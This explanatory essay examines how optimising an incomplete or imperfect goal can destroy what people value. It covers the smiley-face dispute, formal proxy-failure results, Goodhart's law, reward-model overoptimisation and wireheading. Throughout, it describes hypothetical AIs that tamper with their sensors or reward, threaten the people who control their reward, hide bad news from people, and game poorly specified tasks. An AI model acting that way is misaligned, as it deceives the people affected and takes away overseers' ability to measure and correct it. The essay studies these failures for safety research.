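# How a superintelligent optimiser could destroy what people value, and whether part of it can be protected

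## The smiling-face proposal and the problems found in it

A superintelligence is a machine far more intelligent than any human at nearly every kind of task. Nobody has shown how to give such a machine a goal that covers everything people care about, and a machine that pursues an incomplete goal very effectively may destroy whatever the goal leaves out, even if it bears no one ill will. Writers on AI safety have worked on this danger since the early 2000s, and one of the oldest examples they discuss is a proposal to make machines love people by rewarding the machines for signs of human happiness, such as smiles.

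An optimiser is a system that searches for actions that score highly on some objective and carries them out. A chess program is a narrow optimiser, and a superintelligence with a goal would be a very general one. A final goal is what the system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with the final goal. For example, a machine with the final goal of curing a disease would probably try to get money, computers and laboratory space. People rarely manage to write down exactly what they value, so the objective they give a machine is usually a proxy, which stands in for what they value but does not fully match it. Exam results are a proxy for learning.

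### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made the proposal in a column for the journal *Computer Graphics*. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected people to build intelligent machines within about a hundred years and much more intelligent ones soon after. He did not think rules would keep people safe from these machines, because all laws are ambiguous and someone has to use judgement to apply them. This includes Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human being and require it to obey orders. Hibbard disliked the idea of a superintelligent machine searching such laws for loopholes, as a lawyer might.

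He preferred to work on the machine's motives. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more complex machines as an innate source of reinforcement, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness and measures such as health and wealth, and those predictions would act as reinforcement too.

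Smiles were only one sign among several, and Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. In the same column, he warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because that might reinforce behaviour that led to the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted machines to follow the example of a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed, and to have no values in their own interest. He hoped voters would come to support regulations requiring this, much as they support safety rules for cars.

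### The dispute over tiny smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), thought the design would be fatal. In May 2003 he wrote on a mailing list that a euphoria drug would satisfy it, and so would quintillions of tiny manufactured mannequins. The design would seem to work until the machine had the physical means to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that this described a crude stimulus-response loop, not intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions using a model of the world, which would connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. Babies, in his account, start out loving their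 mothers for warmth, milk and smiles, and develop richer values from there. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him but had never led him to think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

The comparison is fair up to a point, but evolution shaped a baby's brain for living among people. The two men disagreed about whether a machine without that inheritance would develop in the same direction.

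The dispute became better known through a chapter that Yudkowsky wrote for the Oxford collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* and circulated in draft in 2006. Yudkowsky (2008) used Hibbard's column as an example of technical failure, in which code runs exactly as written but does not do what its programmers think it does. He compared it to a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days. He asked whether a machine that learned about happiness from smiling faces might likewise accept a tiny picture of a smiley face as happiness, and whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" if the machine had the power to do it.

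Hibbard objected at once in a message of 5 June, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006). He complained that he had never proposed using networks like the army's, that any superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that he had already moved on to a newer design. His online *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) puts the complaint most sharply, saying that Yudkowsky assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

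Yudkowsky thought that this judged a machine stupid by how far its goals were from Hibbard's own. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the machine is its code, so it does not look the code over and hand back any that is wrong. Early on, the machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers never get the chance to mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, it can make so many that the trainers' frowns count for very little.

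He also distinguished discriminating between pictures from classifying them, in an exchange that Hibbard (2006) posted on 15 June in another message titled *Re: Two draft papers*. Discriminating between two pictures means finding that they differ, which any computer can do. Classifying them means putting each on one side of a line, and the pictures themselves do not determine where the line is. If the training examples contain human smiles, cats and boats, a rule that admits molecular smiley faces fits the examples as well as a rule that excludes such faces. Hibbard replied that people agree very broadly about such lines, which is how they understand one another, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn the human classification if agreement with humans reinforced its learning.

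Hibbard's newer design, proposed in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), replaced the fixed recogniser with two layers of learning. One set of processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the humans it currently recognised. Another set would learn how to act in the world, reinforced by happiness as the first set recognised it. Hibbard gave long-term happiness much more weight than immediate pleasure, and suggested weighting unhappiness more heavily than happiness. He also suggested that the dead might continue to count as maximally unhappy, so that the system would gain nothing by killing unhappy people.

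Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because the machine could now manufacture tiny speakers that voiced approval. Two years later, in *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined the machine copying things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

The charge of contradiction seems to succeed only against a machine that cannot tell a face from a picture of one. A machine could tell them apart and still receive reinforcement for both. The 2004 design responds to this by rewarding the machine for drawing the line where people draw it, but then much depends on what counts as a person and what counts as agreement. Neither man could settle the matter, because Hibbard had no algorithm to show that was free of the problem, and Yudkowsky had not shown that every form of reinforcement learning must suffer from it.

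Hibbard eventually gave up the proposal for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken, and now called it moot. His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), uses equations to describe unintended machine behaviour and designs that would avoid it. The title page lists him at both Yudkowsky's institute and Wisconsin.

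### Three problems with a plausible plan

Hibbard's design relied on reinforcement learning, in which a machine receives a number, the reward, through a sensor or some other input and learns whatever behaviour brings in more of it. Richard Sutton conjectured in 2004 that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total reward, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. A utility function, by contrast, assigns a number to states of the world as the machine models them, including parts it cannot currently observe, and the machine chooses the plan with the highest expected number. Suppose a camera issues a reward whenever a smile appears in front of it. A machine that maximises the reward can collect a lot of it by showing the camera photographs of smiles. A machine whose utility function counts happy people has no reason to do this, because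 the photographs add no happy people to its model of the world.

Yudkowsky used this distinction in his essay *Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness* (30 August 2008). He expected Hibbard's original machine to take control of its own sensors and feed itself pictures of smiles, a form of wireheading. He then repaired the design by giving the machine a utility function over happiness in the world, and asked what could still go wrong.

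He guessed that the proposal had appealed to its author through qualitative reasoning, which tracks the direction of effects but not their size. For example, turning up the burner makes water boil sooner. The reasoning behind the proposal would have followed the same pattern, with steps that are each roughly true in ordinary life: happier people smile more, smiles reinforce the machine's behaviour, the machine does more of what makes people happy, and happiness is good.

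A strong searcher, however, finds new ways to achieve its goal. People have done this with food, which they first hunted and gathered, then farmed, and now also feed to some hospital patients through a tube, with synthetic vitamins added. A weak AI can obtain smiles only by pleasing the people around it. An AI with its own nanotechnology, which can build things molecule by molecule, can produce the easiest object to make that it counts as a smile. The plan therefore looks sound during testing and fails afterwards. A contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes the same failure in a learning algorithm whose makers show it happy, smiling humans as examples of high value. Early experience seems to confirm the method, until the machine is clever enough to invent molecular manufacturing.

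The catastrophic version assumes a machine that nobody else can stop. One reader of the 2008 essay rejected that premise and expected an ecosystem of intelligences, each with a reason to stop any other from getting too far ahead, since its own survival could depend on it. In such a world, a machine might still pursue its goal in ways its makers never intended, but the harm would probably be smaller and people would have more chance to react.

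The repaired machine also needs a boundary for the concept of happiness, which is hard to convey. A tiny program with little more than a reward centre holding an enormous number might qualify as supremely happy. The machine's designers would almost certainly not have included such a program in their training examples, because they would never have seen one. Yudkowsky also doubted that they could find the fault by inspecting the machine's internal definition of happiness. If fifteen considerations affect what a person would call true happiness, an inspector might easily fail to notice that one is missing.

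Even if the designers conveyed the human concept of happiness exactly, the machine would pursue happiness and nothing else. Yudkowsky gives the example of a parent who is proud of a daughter on a one-way voyage to a distant supercluster of galaxies, and who will almost certainly never hear from her again. The ship is then lost with everyone on board. A machine that values only happiness has no reason to tell the parent and a good reason to conceal the loss. By the same standard, it might rewire people's brains or, since the dead are not unhappy, kill everyone and replace them with other sentient beings that don't object to permanent bliss in a jar.

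The parent's happiness was real while the ship was intact, and nothing in the parent has changed since, so it is still real. Someone who excludes every bad case by saying that it isn't real happiness ends up using "happiness" to mean "good", and the designers still have to describe the whole of human value.

The machine in these cases is not hostile to truth or human life. Yudkowsky compared it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. During the match, the number of pieces on white squares minus the number on black squares kept changing, though neither player was trying to change it. Truth could disappear from the world in the same way, as a side effect of steering towards happiness. Human technology already has more side effects as it grows more powerful, and a machine that controlled most of the future would have correspondingly large ones. These examples do not show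 whether leaving out a single value would lose nearly everything of value, a claim known as the fragility of value.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted such cases differently in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls a failure malignant if it involves human extinction, which leaves no second try. Only a project that has largely succeeded in building a very competent machine can fail this badly. *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group on the book, lists three kinds of malignant failure. Perverse instantiation means achieving a goal as worded, but in a way its makers would reject. For example, a machine whose goal is to make people smile might manipulate their facial muscles or brain chemistry. It would know what its makers had meant, but its goal would be the smile. In infrastructure profusion, the machine harms people by turning most resources into equipment for its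 goal. Even the goal of making ten paperclips can lead there, because the machine can always use more resources to become surer that there are ten. Mind crime is the mistreatment of computations that matter morally, such as simulated people whom the machine creates to study psychology and then destroys. A participant in the group doubted that mind crime fits Bostrom's definition of malignant failure, since it does not stop actual humans from living their lives and could easily happen twice. The molecular smiley faces would be a perverse instantiation, and making enough of them to fill a galaxy would also require infrastructure profusion.

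A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay asked whether anyone could ever tell that everything of value was safe before the end of an AI's "infrahuman" stage, the period when it is still too weak to break the assumptions its designers relied on. People already don't protect everything very well, the reader added, so "maybe it's more important to protect what you can". Yudkowsky argues that a powerful optimiser may eliminate anything its utility function does not explicitly protect, so a partial list might not protect even the things on it. The reader's suggestion is worth following only if designers can protect some valuable things without describing all the others, and can confirm that the protection works while they are still able to correct it.

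## Why pushing hard on an incomplete goal can make things worse

Suppose a machine manages a town's supplies of food and medicine. The town has 2 units of each, and enough spare labour and materials to make 6 more units of either. People value both goods, but the machine's goal counts only food. At first, the machine turns the spare resources into food and everyone gains, because the town now has 8 units of food and still has its medicine. Once the spare resources run out, the machine can make more food only by taking resources from medicine. It does so, and the town ends up with 10 units of food and no medicine.

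How much this matters depends on how the two goods combine. True value might be the sum of their square roots, so that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. Or it might be the square root of their product, so that neither good is worth anything without the other.

| Food, medicine | Sum of square roots | Square root of product |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 (start) | 2.83 | 2 |
| 8, 2 (spare units used up) | 4.24 | 4 |
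| 10, 0 (end) | 3.16 | 0 |
| 5, 5 (best possible) | 4.47 | 5 |

Either way, value rises and then falls, because the machine keeps making more food after it runs out of ways to do so without reducing anything else. Under the sum, the town still ends up slightly better off than it started, while under the product, value falls to zero. If value were just the total number of units, the last step would do no harm, since 10 + 0 equals 8 + 2.

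### When leaving something out is costly

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete goal must eventually do harm. Their model describes the world by L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people care about. True utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. A state is physically possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. In the town, C(s) is food plus medicine minus 10. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine's proxy depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and rises with each of those. The machine changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as the physical limits allow.

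The paper first proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the goal is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal includes, so the state would not be final.

That may be tolerable if the floors are high. The main theorem concerns the set of states that are possible and have utility of at least u, {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}. Suppose this set is compact for every u, meaning that it contains its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Then for any incomplete proxy and any level u, however low, utility ends up at u or below, provided an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that the machine can maximise while utility keeps returning to u or higher.

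Diminishing returns are one way to meet the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity approaches zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows, U and C are each sums of separate terms for the attributes, and the marginal cost of each attribute stays above some fixed positive amount.

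How low the omitted good can fall matters just as much. Medicine cannot fall below zero, so the town's loss has a limit. Suppose instead that the omitted good is a bank balance, which can go negative, and that an amount s of either good adds 1 − e^(−s) to true value. The start (2, 2) is then worth 1.73, (8, 2) is worth 1.86 and (10, 0) is worth 1.00. If the town can borrow 5 units, the machine continues to (15, −5), which is worth about −146, and a higher credit limit would allow an even greater loss.

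The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, all of which compete for users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers might reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality. True utility then rises, levels off and eventually falls below its starting point, whichever two attributes they reward.

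Much of this depends on C rising with every attribute, so that each omitted attribute uses up resources without helping the machine reach its goal. If sick farmers grew less food, a machine that counted only food would have a reason to keep some medicine. The theorem therefore applies best to things that are no use to the machine, and a very capable machine might find substitutes for many things it once found useful.

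Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two kinds of remedy work within the model, under the added assumptions that U is concave, C is convex and both are smooth. In one, the machine leaves every omitted attribute at its starting level. Each gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then an equal gain in utility, and the town's machine would stop at (8, 2). However, the machine would have to leave many attributes unchanged that nobody has listed.

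The other remedy is for a person to regularly replace the proxy or to switch the machine off. If the machine might wreck something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only as far as this improves the proxy. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest current sensitivities, every small enough gain in it is a real gain.

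If value in the town is the sum of the square roots of the amounts of food and medicine, then with 8 units of food and 2 of medicine, another unit of medicine is worth about twice as much as another unit of food. The person would switch the goal to medicine, let the machine move resources back until there were 5 units of each, and stop it there. In larger worlds, combining both remedies leads to the best possible state, provided the person keeps choosing a proxy made of the most and least sensitive attributes.

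This is hard for the person, who has to know which attributes matter most at each moment. The machine must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not stop them from changing its goal. It is far from clear that anyone could count on a superintelligence to meet either condition.

### Goals that include every attribute

Designers might instead list everything people value but weight it wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth (2026) criticised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for considering only proxies with missing attributes. The paper itself examines what can happen when a machine's values pass a demanding test of similarity to human values.

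Let f be the value people give to each state of the world, and g the value the machine gives it. An optimiser with power k starts with a probability distribution over states and shifts it towards states that g rates highly. When k = 0, the distribution stays the same. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states where g is close to its maximum. The proxy g is called η-catastrophic if the expected value of f ends up at or below η for every such optimiser and every starting distribution that gives all states some chance. It is simply called catastrophic if η is the lowest value f can take.

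Cross and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which states of the world are points on a line from 0 to 1. The proxy has a single highest point, where human value is lowest. They apply a Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where g is the target and k is the optimiser's power, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. They plot the results for increasing k, first with human value as the target and then with the proxy. At low power, the probability jumps around. At high power, it concentrates on the best state when the target is human value, and on the worst state when the target is the proxy.

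A simplified example shows why weak optimisation can look safe. Suppose people and the machine both assign a value of 0.9 to a tenth of all states and 0 to nearly all the others. The machine assigns 1 to the remaining millionth, which people consider worthless. With no optimisation, expected human value is 0.09. At k = 50 it is about 0.90, and the machine lands in the bad states about 0.15% of the time. At k = 200 it lands there more than 99.9% of the time. A weak optimiser seldom reaches the bad states because they are rare, but as optimisation strengthens, their slightly higher score outweighs their rarity.

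The theorem behind the example covers worlds with any finite number of dimensions. Suppose training guarantees that the proxy, g, differs from what people value, f, by more than α on less than a fraction β of test cases. However small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy meets this guarantee. The proof constructs one by copying f, slightly trimming its extremes, and adding an upward spike at the state people like least. The spike is so narrow that the test cases almost always miss it. A second, downward spike only keeps the proxy on the same scale from 0 to 1.

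The same can happen in a finite world. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two railway switches and agrees with people about three of the four settings, but values the fourth most, which makes two trains crash. Twenty switches would have more than a million settings, and one error of this kind would be enough to cause a crash.

These results prove that such proxies exist, but they don't show how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spiked proxy is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strong test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require a distribution over the values that training might produce. They suggest one that favours simple functions, but the estimate would depend on what counts as simple for a given training process.

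Their result about attributes builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The value the machine assigns to an outcome rises continuously with every attribute that people care about, so the machine can be wrong only about the rates at which it trades them off. The set of possible attribute combinations is bounded, and its Pareto frontier consists of the combinations from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. An η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people.

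In the town, the frontier contains every way of dividing 10 units between food and medicine. A goal equal to twice the food plus the medicine includes both goods, but it is highest at (10, 0), because each unit moved from medicine to food raises it by one. If true value is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, people get 3.16 when they could have had 4.47. This goal is 3.16-catastrophic under the definition, so "catastrophic" can cover fairly mild losses. Cross and colleagues give a similar example of a restaurant agent whose goal rises with both meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent may still serve as many cheap meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

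Such a proxy can bring about the worst possible state only if the set of possibilities has an unusual shape. It must contain a state compared with which every other possible state is better in at least one attribute and worse in at least one other. A tilted diamond has such corners, but Cross and colleagues call this shape "not terribly natural". The town's possibilities don't have this shape, since 10 units of food are still better than nothing at all.

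The result therefore requires that the frontier includes points people value little, that the machine optimises without limit, and that its designers cannot control the trade-offs it makes. Under these conditions, a complete list of human values is not enough. The paper recommends designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which pick at random among the better actions.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies goals that score only outcomes, not how the agent reached them. It defines performance as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. One baseline is an agent that acts with no information, which is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The other is an agent that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal, which may rearrange the world beyond recognition.

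Under these conditions, virtually any fixed goal of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designers supply impractically many bits of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, much as stopping the town's machine at 8 units of food would have. The argument concerns scenarios in which the vast majority of outcomes are worth close to nothing. Someone who thinks human value is fairly robust would probably dispute that premise.

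### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law now means the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when someone makes it a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises.

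Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. For example, a basketball team that chooses players by height alone will get tall players who are less skilled, on average, than their height would suggest. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the world outside the range in which the correlation held. In the town, for example, more food was correlated with better lives until the spare resources ran out. Causal Goodhart occurs when raising the proxy does not raise the goal, because something else caused both. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy.

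Regressional Goodhart wastes effort but need not do harm. If a proxy equals true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then true value rises on average by half of each gain in the proxy. Because this average never falls as the proxy rises, a measured decline in true value is evidence of some other mechanism. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the proxy and true value changes only when the optimisation is strong enough.

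### Measurements on learned reward models

Researchers can measure this in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, many times over. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, as a proxy for what people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-type language models against the proxies and recorded the gold scores as well. They optimised using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers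 and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

They measured how far a model had moved from its original behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over answers x drawn from the new distribution P, where Q is the original distribution. With d for the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed

- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling;
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

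The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves rise and then fall while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held at n = 60,000, well beyond the data used to choose it.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so optimisation did less damage, and more training data also helped. Language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at nearly the same divergence, though two sizes are limited evidence. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

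Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, using the rate at which GPT-4 preferred their answers instead of the gold score. Correcting for length did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

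In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models to find out how much additional data helps. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they looked for the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach before overoptimisation set in, with n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

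√(log M) grows very slowly. It rises by only about 40% when M goes from 600 comparisons to 300,000, and doubling it means raising M to its fourth power. The √(log M) curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were noiseless, and about 95% to 96% when Aouad and colleagues added random errors that changed a third of the labels. A curve in log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than that it follows √(log M) exactly.

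Aouad and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the average gain in a simplified model where the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The limit is σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. Developers should therefore let K grow only about as fast as log(pM). Pushing further risks overoptimisation, because the data contain no more information about which answers are better. Neither Aouad and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tested the curves against human judgements. Aouad and colleagues also reweighted or selected existing answers rather than training a language model by reinforcement learning.

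### Penalties for straying from normal behaviour

Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the trained model close to the original, where the reward model is more reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score for a given KL divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

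*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is error. Whether the penalty can be relied on depends on how quickly extreme values of X become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. If X is heavy-tailed, very large errors are still rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution.

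If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the original model arbitrarily close to zero. It behaves like the original model nearly all the time and occasionally produces something with an enormous score. For example, if a model changes so that 1% of its answers score 1,000, its average reward rises by about 10. If the original probability of a score above x was x⁻³, a heavy tail, the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Scoring 100,000 on one answer in 10,000 raises the average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of only about 0.002 nats. If the original probability was instead e⁻ˣ, a light tail, the KL divergence is about 10 nats for either change.

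When the error is heavy-tailed and true utility is not, a model can therefore earn a huge reward despite the penalty, with no more true utility than the original model had. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the resulting model is not necessarily worse than the original. They prove that such policies exist, but think ordinary training may well not find them. If the error and true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets true utility grow without limit. They doubt that the two are independent in practice.

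In two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, rewards for tens of thousands of token sequences looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found only very improbable sequences. A model that produced the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by more than 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but rewards from other sources may have heavier tails, as many real-world quantities do.

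Optimising a measure too hard can also harm the true goal if the discrepancy between the two has a heavy tail. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tail of this discrepancy determines whether too much optimisation is useless for the true goal (the weak Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (the strong Goodhart's law).

Limiting rewards to a fixed range would prevent the runaway scores, and a different penalty might too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes the Rényi divergence, which limits the influence of rare, extreme rewards. For a broad class of tails called sub-Weibull, it keeps the proxy reward bounded at any fixed level of divergence. The machine can still exploit ordinary errors in the reward model up to that bound.

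In all this work the proxy stays fixed while the machine searches for whatever scores well on it. Gao and colleagues thought their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for systems that could.

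## When a machine takes control of its own reward

A more capable machine might change the reward model or the information it receives. This is wireheading, in which a machine takes control of its own reward or measurements instead of doing what its makers meant them to track. The word goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats could press a lever to send a small current into a part of the brain involved in reward. Yampolskiy recounts in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that the rats kept pressing until they lost interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early.

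### What counts as wireheading

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a weather-controlling machine that earns reward for raising air pressure. It could rewrite the counter that stores its reward, interfere with the wire leading to the counter, or threaten the people who decide what to send down the wire. It could also take over all the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each one and pump in air. Armstrong counts all of these as wireheading, but not filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, even though that wouldn't give people the better weather they wanted either.

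By his definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the intended goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that is supposed to measure the goal, so that the channel no longer does. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures. A barometer and the air inside a small dome are both tiny compared with the atmosphere. Releasing the carbon dioxide raises the pressure of the whole atmosphere, so it is a perverse instantiation rather than wireheading.

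Ordinary reward hacking exploits a badly written task and leaves the measuring system alone. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent found it could score more by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly than by finishing the course. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading, because hitting targets is part of what the agent is supposed to do. He would be more inclined to call it wireheading if an agent found a similar trick in a city-building game, where the score is meant to reflect taxes, population, amenities and much else.

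Usage varies. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Tom Everitt of DeepMind uses "reward hacking" for every case in which the reward an agent observes differs from its true performance. He divides these cases into gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward, and tampering, where it changes that process. Wireheading in Armstrong's sense is roughly tampering with whatever measures the goal.

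Wireheading has no sharp boundary. If the domes around the barometers grew until they merged into one dome around the planet, the machine would no longer be wireheading, but there is no obvious size at which that would change. A reader objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead a machine to build medium-sized domes. That may be true, but the definition is still vague. It also depends on what people wanted. If two programs compete for the highest score and nobody cares how they get it, a program that takes over the scoreboard is doing what it was meant to do, so it isn't wireheading.

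An early real case is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields. Eurisko rated its own rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule did nothing except search for highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, so it seemed partly responsible for every good result. According to Yampolskiy, Lenat solved this by keeping the code that evaluated results separate from the code that Eurisko could modify. Yampolskiy expects barriers like this to work for early machines but not for a superintelligence, which could break through them or persuade someone else to.

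### Which agents would falsify their inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. Each of their idealised agents considers every computable world that fits its observations so far, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. It can also use a "delusion box", a device that replaces the agent's input from the world with whatever the agent has programmed the box to send.

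A reinforcement learner receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, as part of what it observes. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. If the box exists, it can supply a reward of 1 at every step, so using it is worth at least p per step, while leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is about 67% if the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without using the box, and about 91% if it expects 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to pass the threshold.

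Another agent in the paper earns utility once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and this utility halves with each extra step it takes. Suppose the real work would take 10 steps and the box could fake the right observations in 2. The agent then uses the box once p exceeds 2^(2−10), or about 0.4%. An agent that earns utility by predicting its observations correctly also uses the box, and programs it to send observations that are easy to predict.

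Only an agent that seeks knowledge behaves as its designers intended. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible, and a box that shows it what it has already chosen to see doesn't help it do that. This solution is rather limited because most people want machines for other jobs.

### Goals defined over a model of the world

One response is to stop treating reward as the goal. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents that aim to maximise expected reward, which is not what people want. He proposed "value learners", which start out uncertain about their own utility function. After a history h of actions and observations, a value learner gives each candidate utility function U a probability P(U | h), and values the history at the sum of P(U | h) × U(h) over all candidates. The designers have to specify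 what counts as evidence for one utility function over another. A value learner gives no value to a faked reward unless the candidate functions or the rule for weighing evidence favour it.

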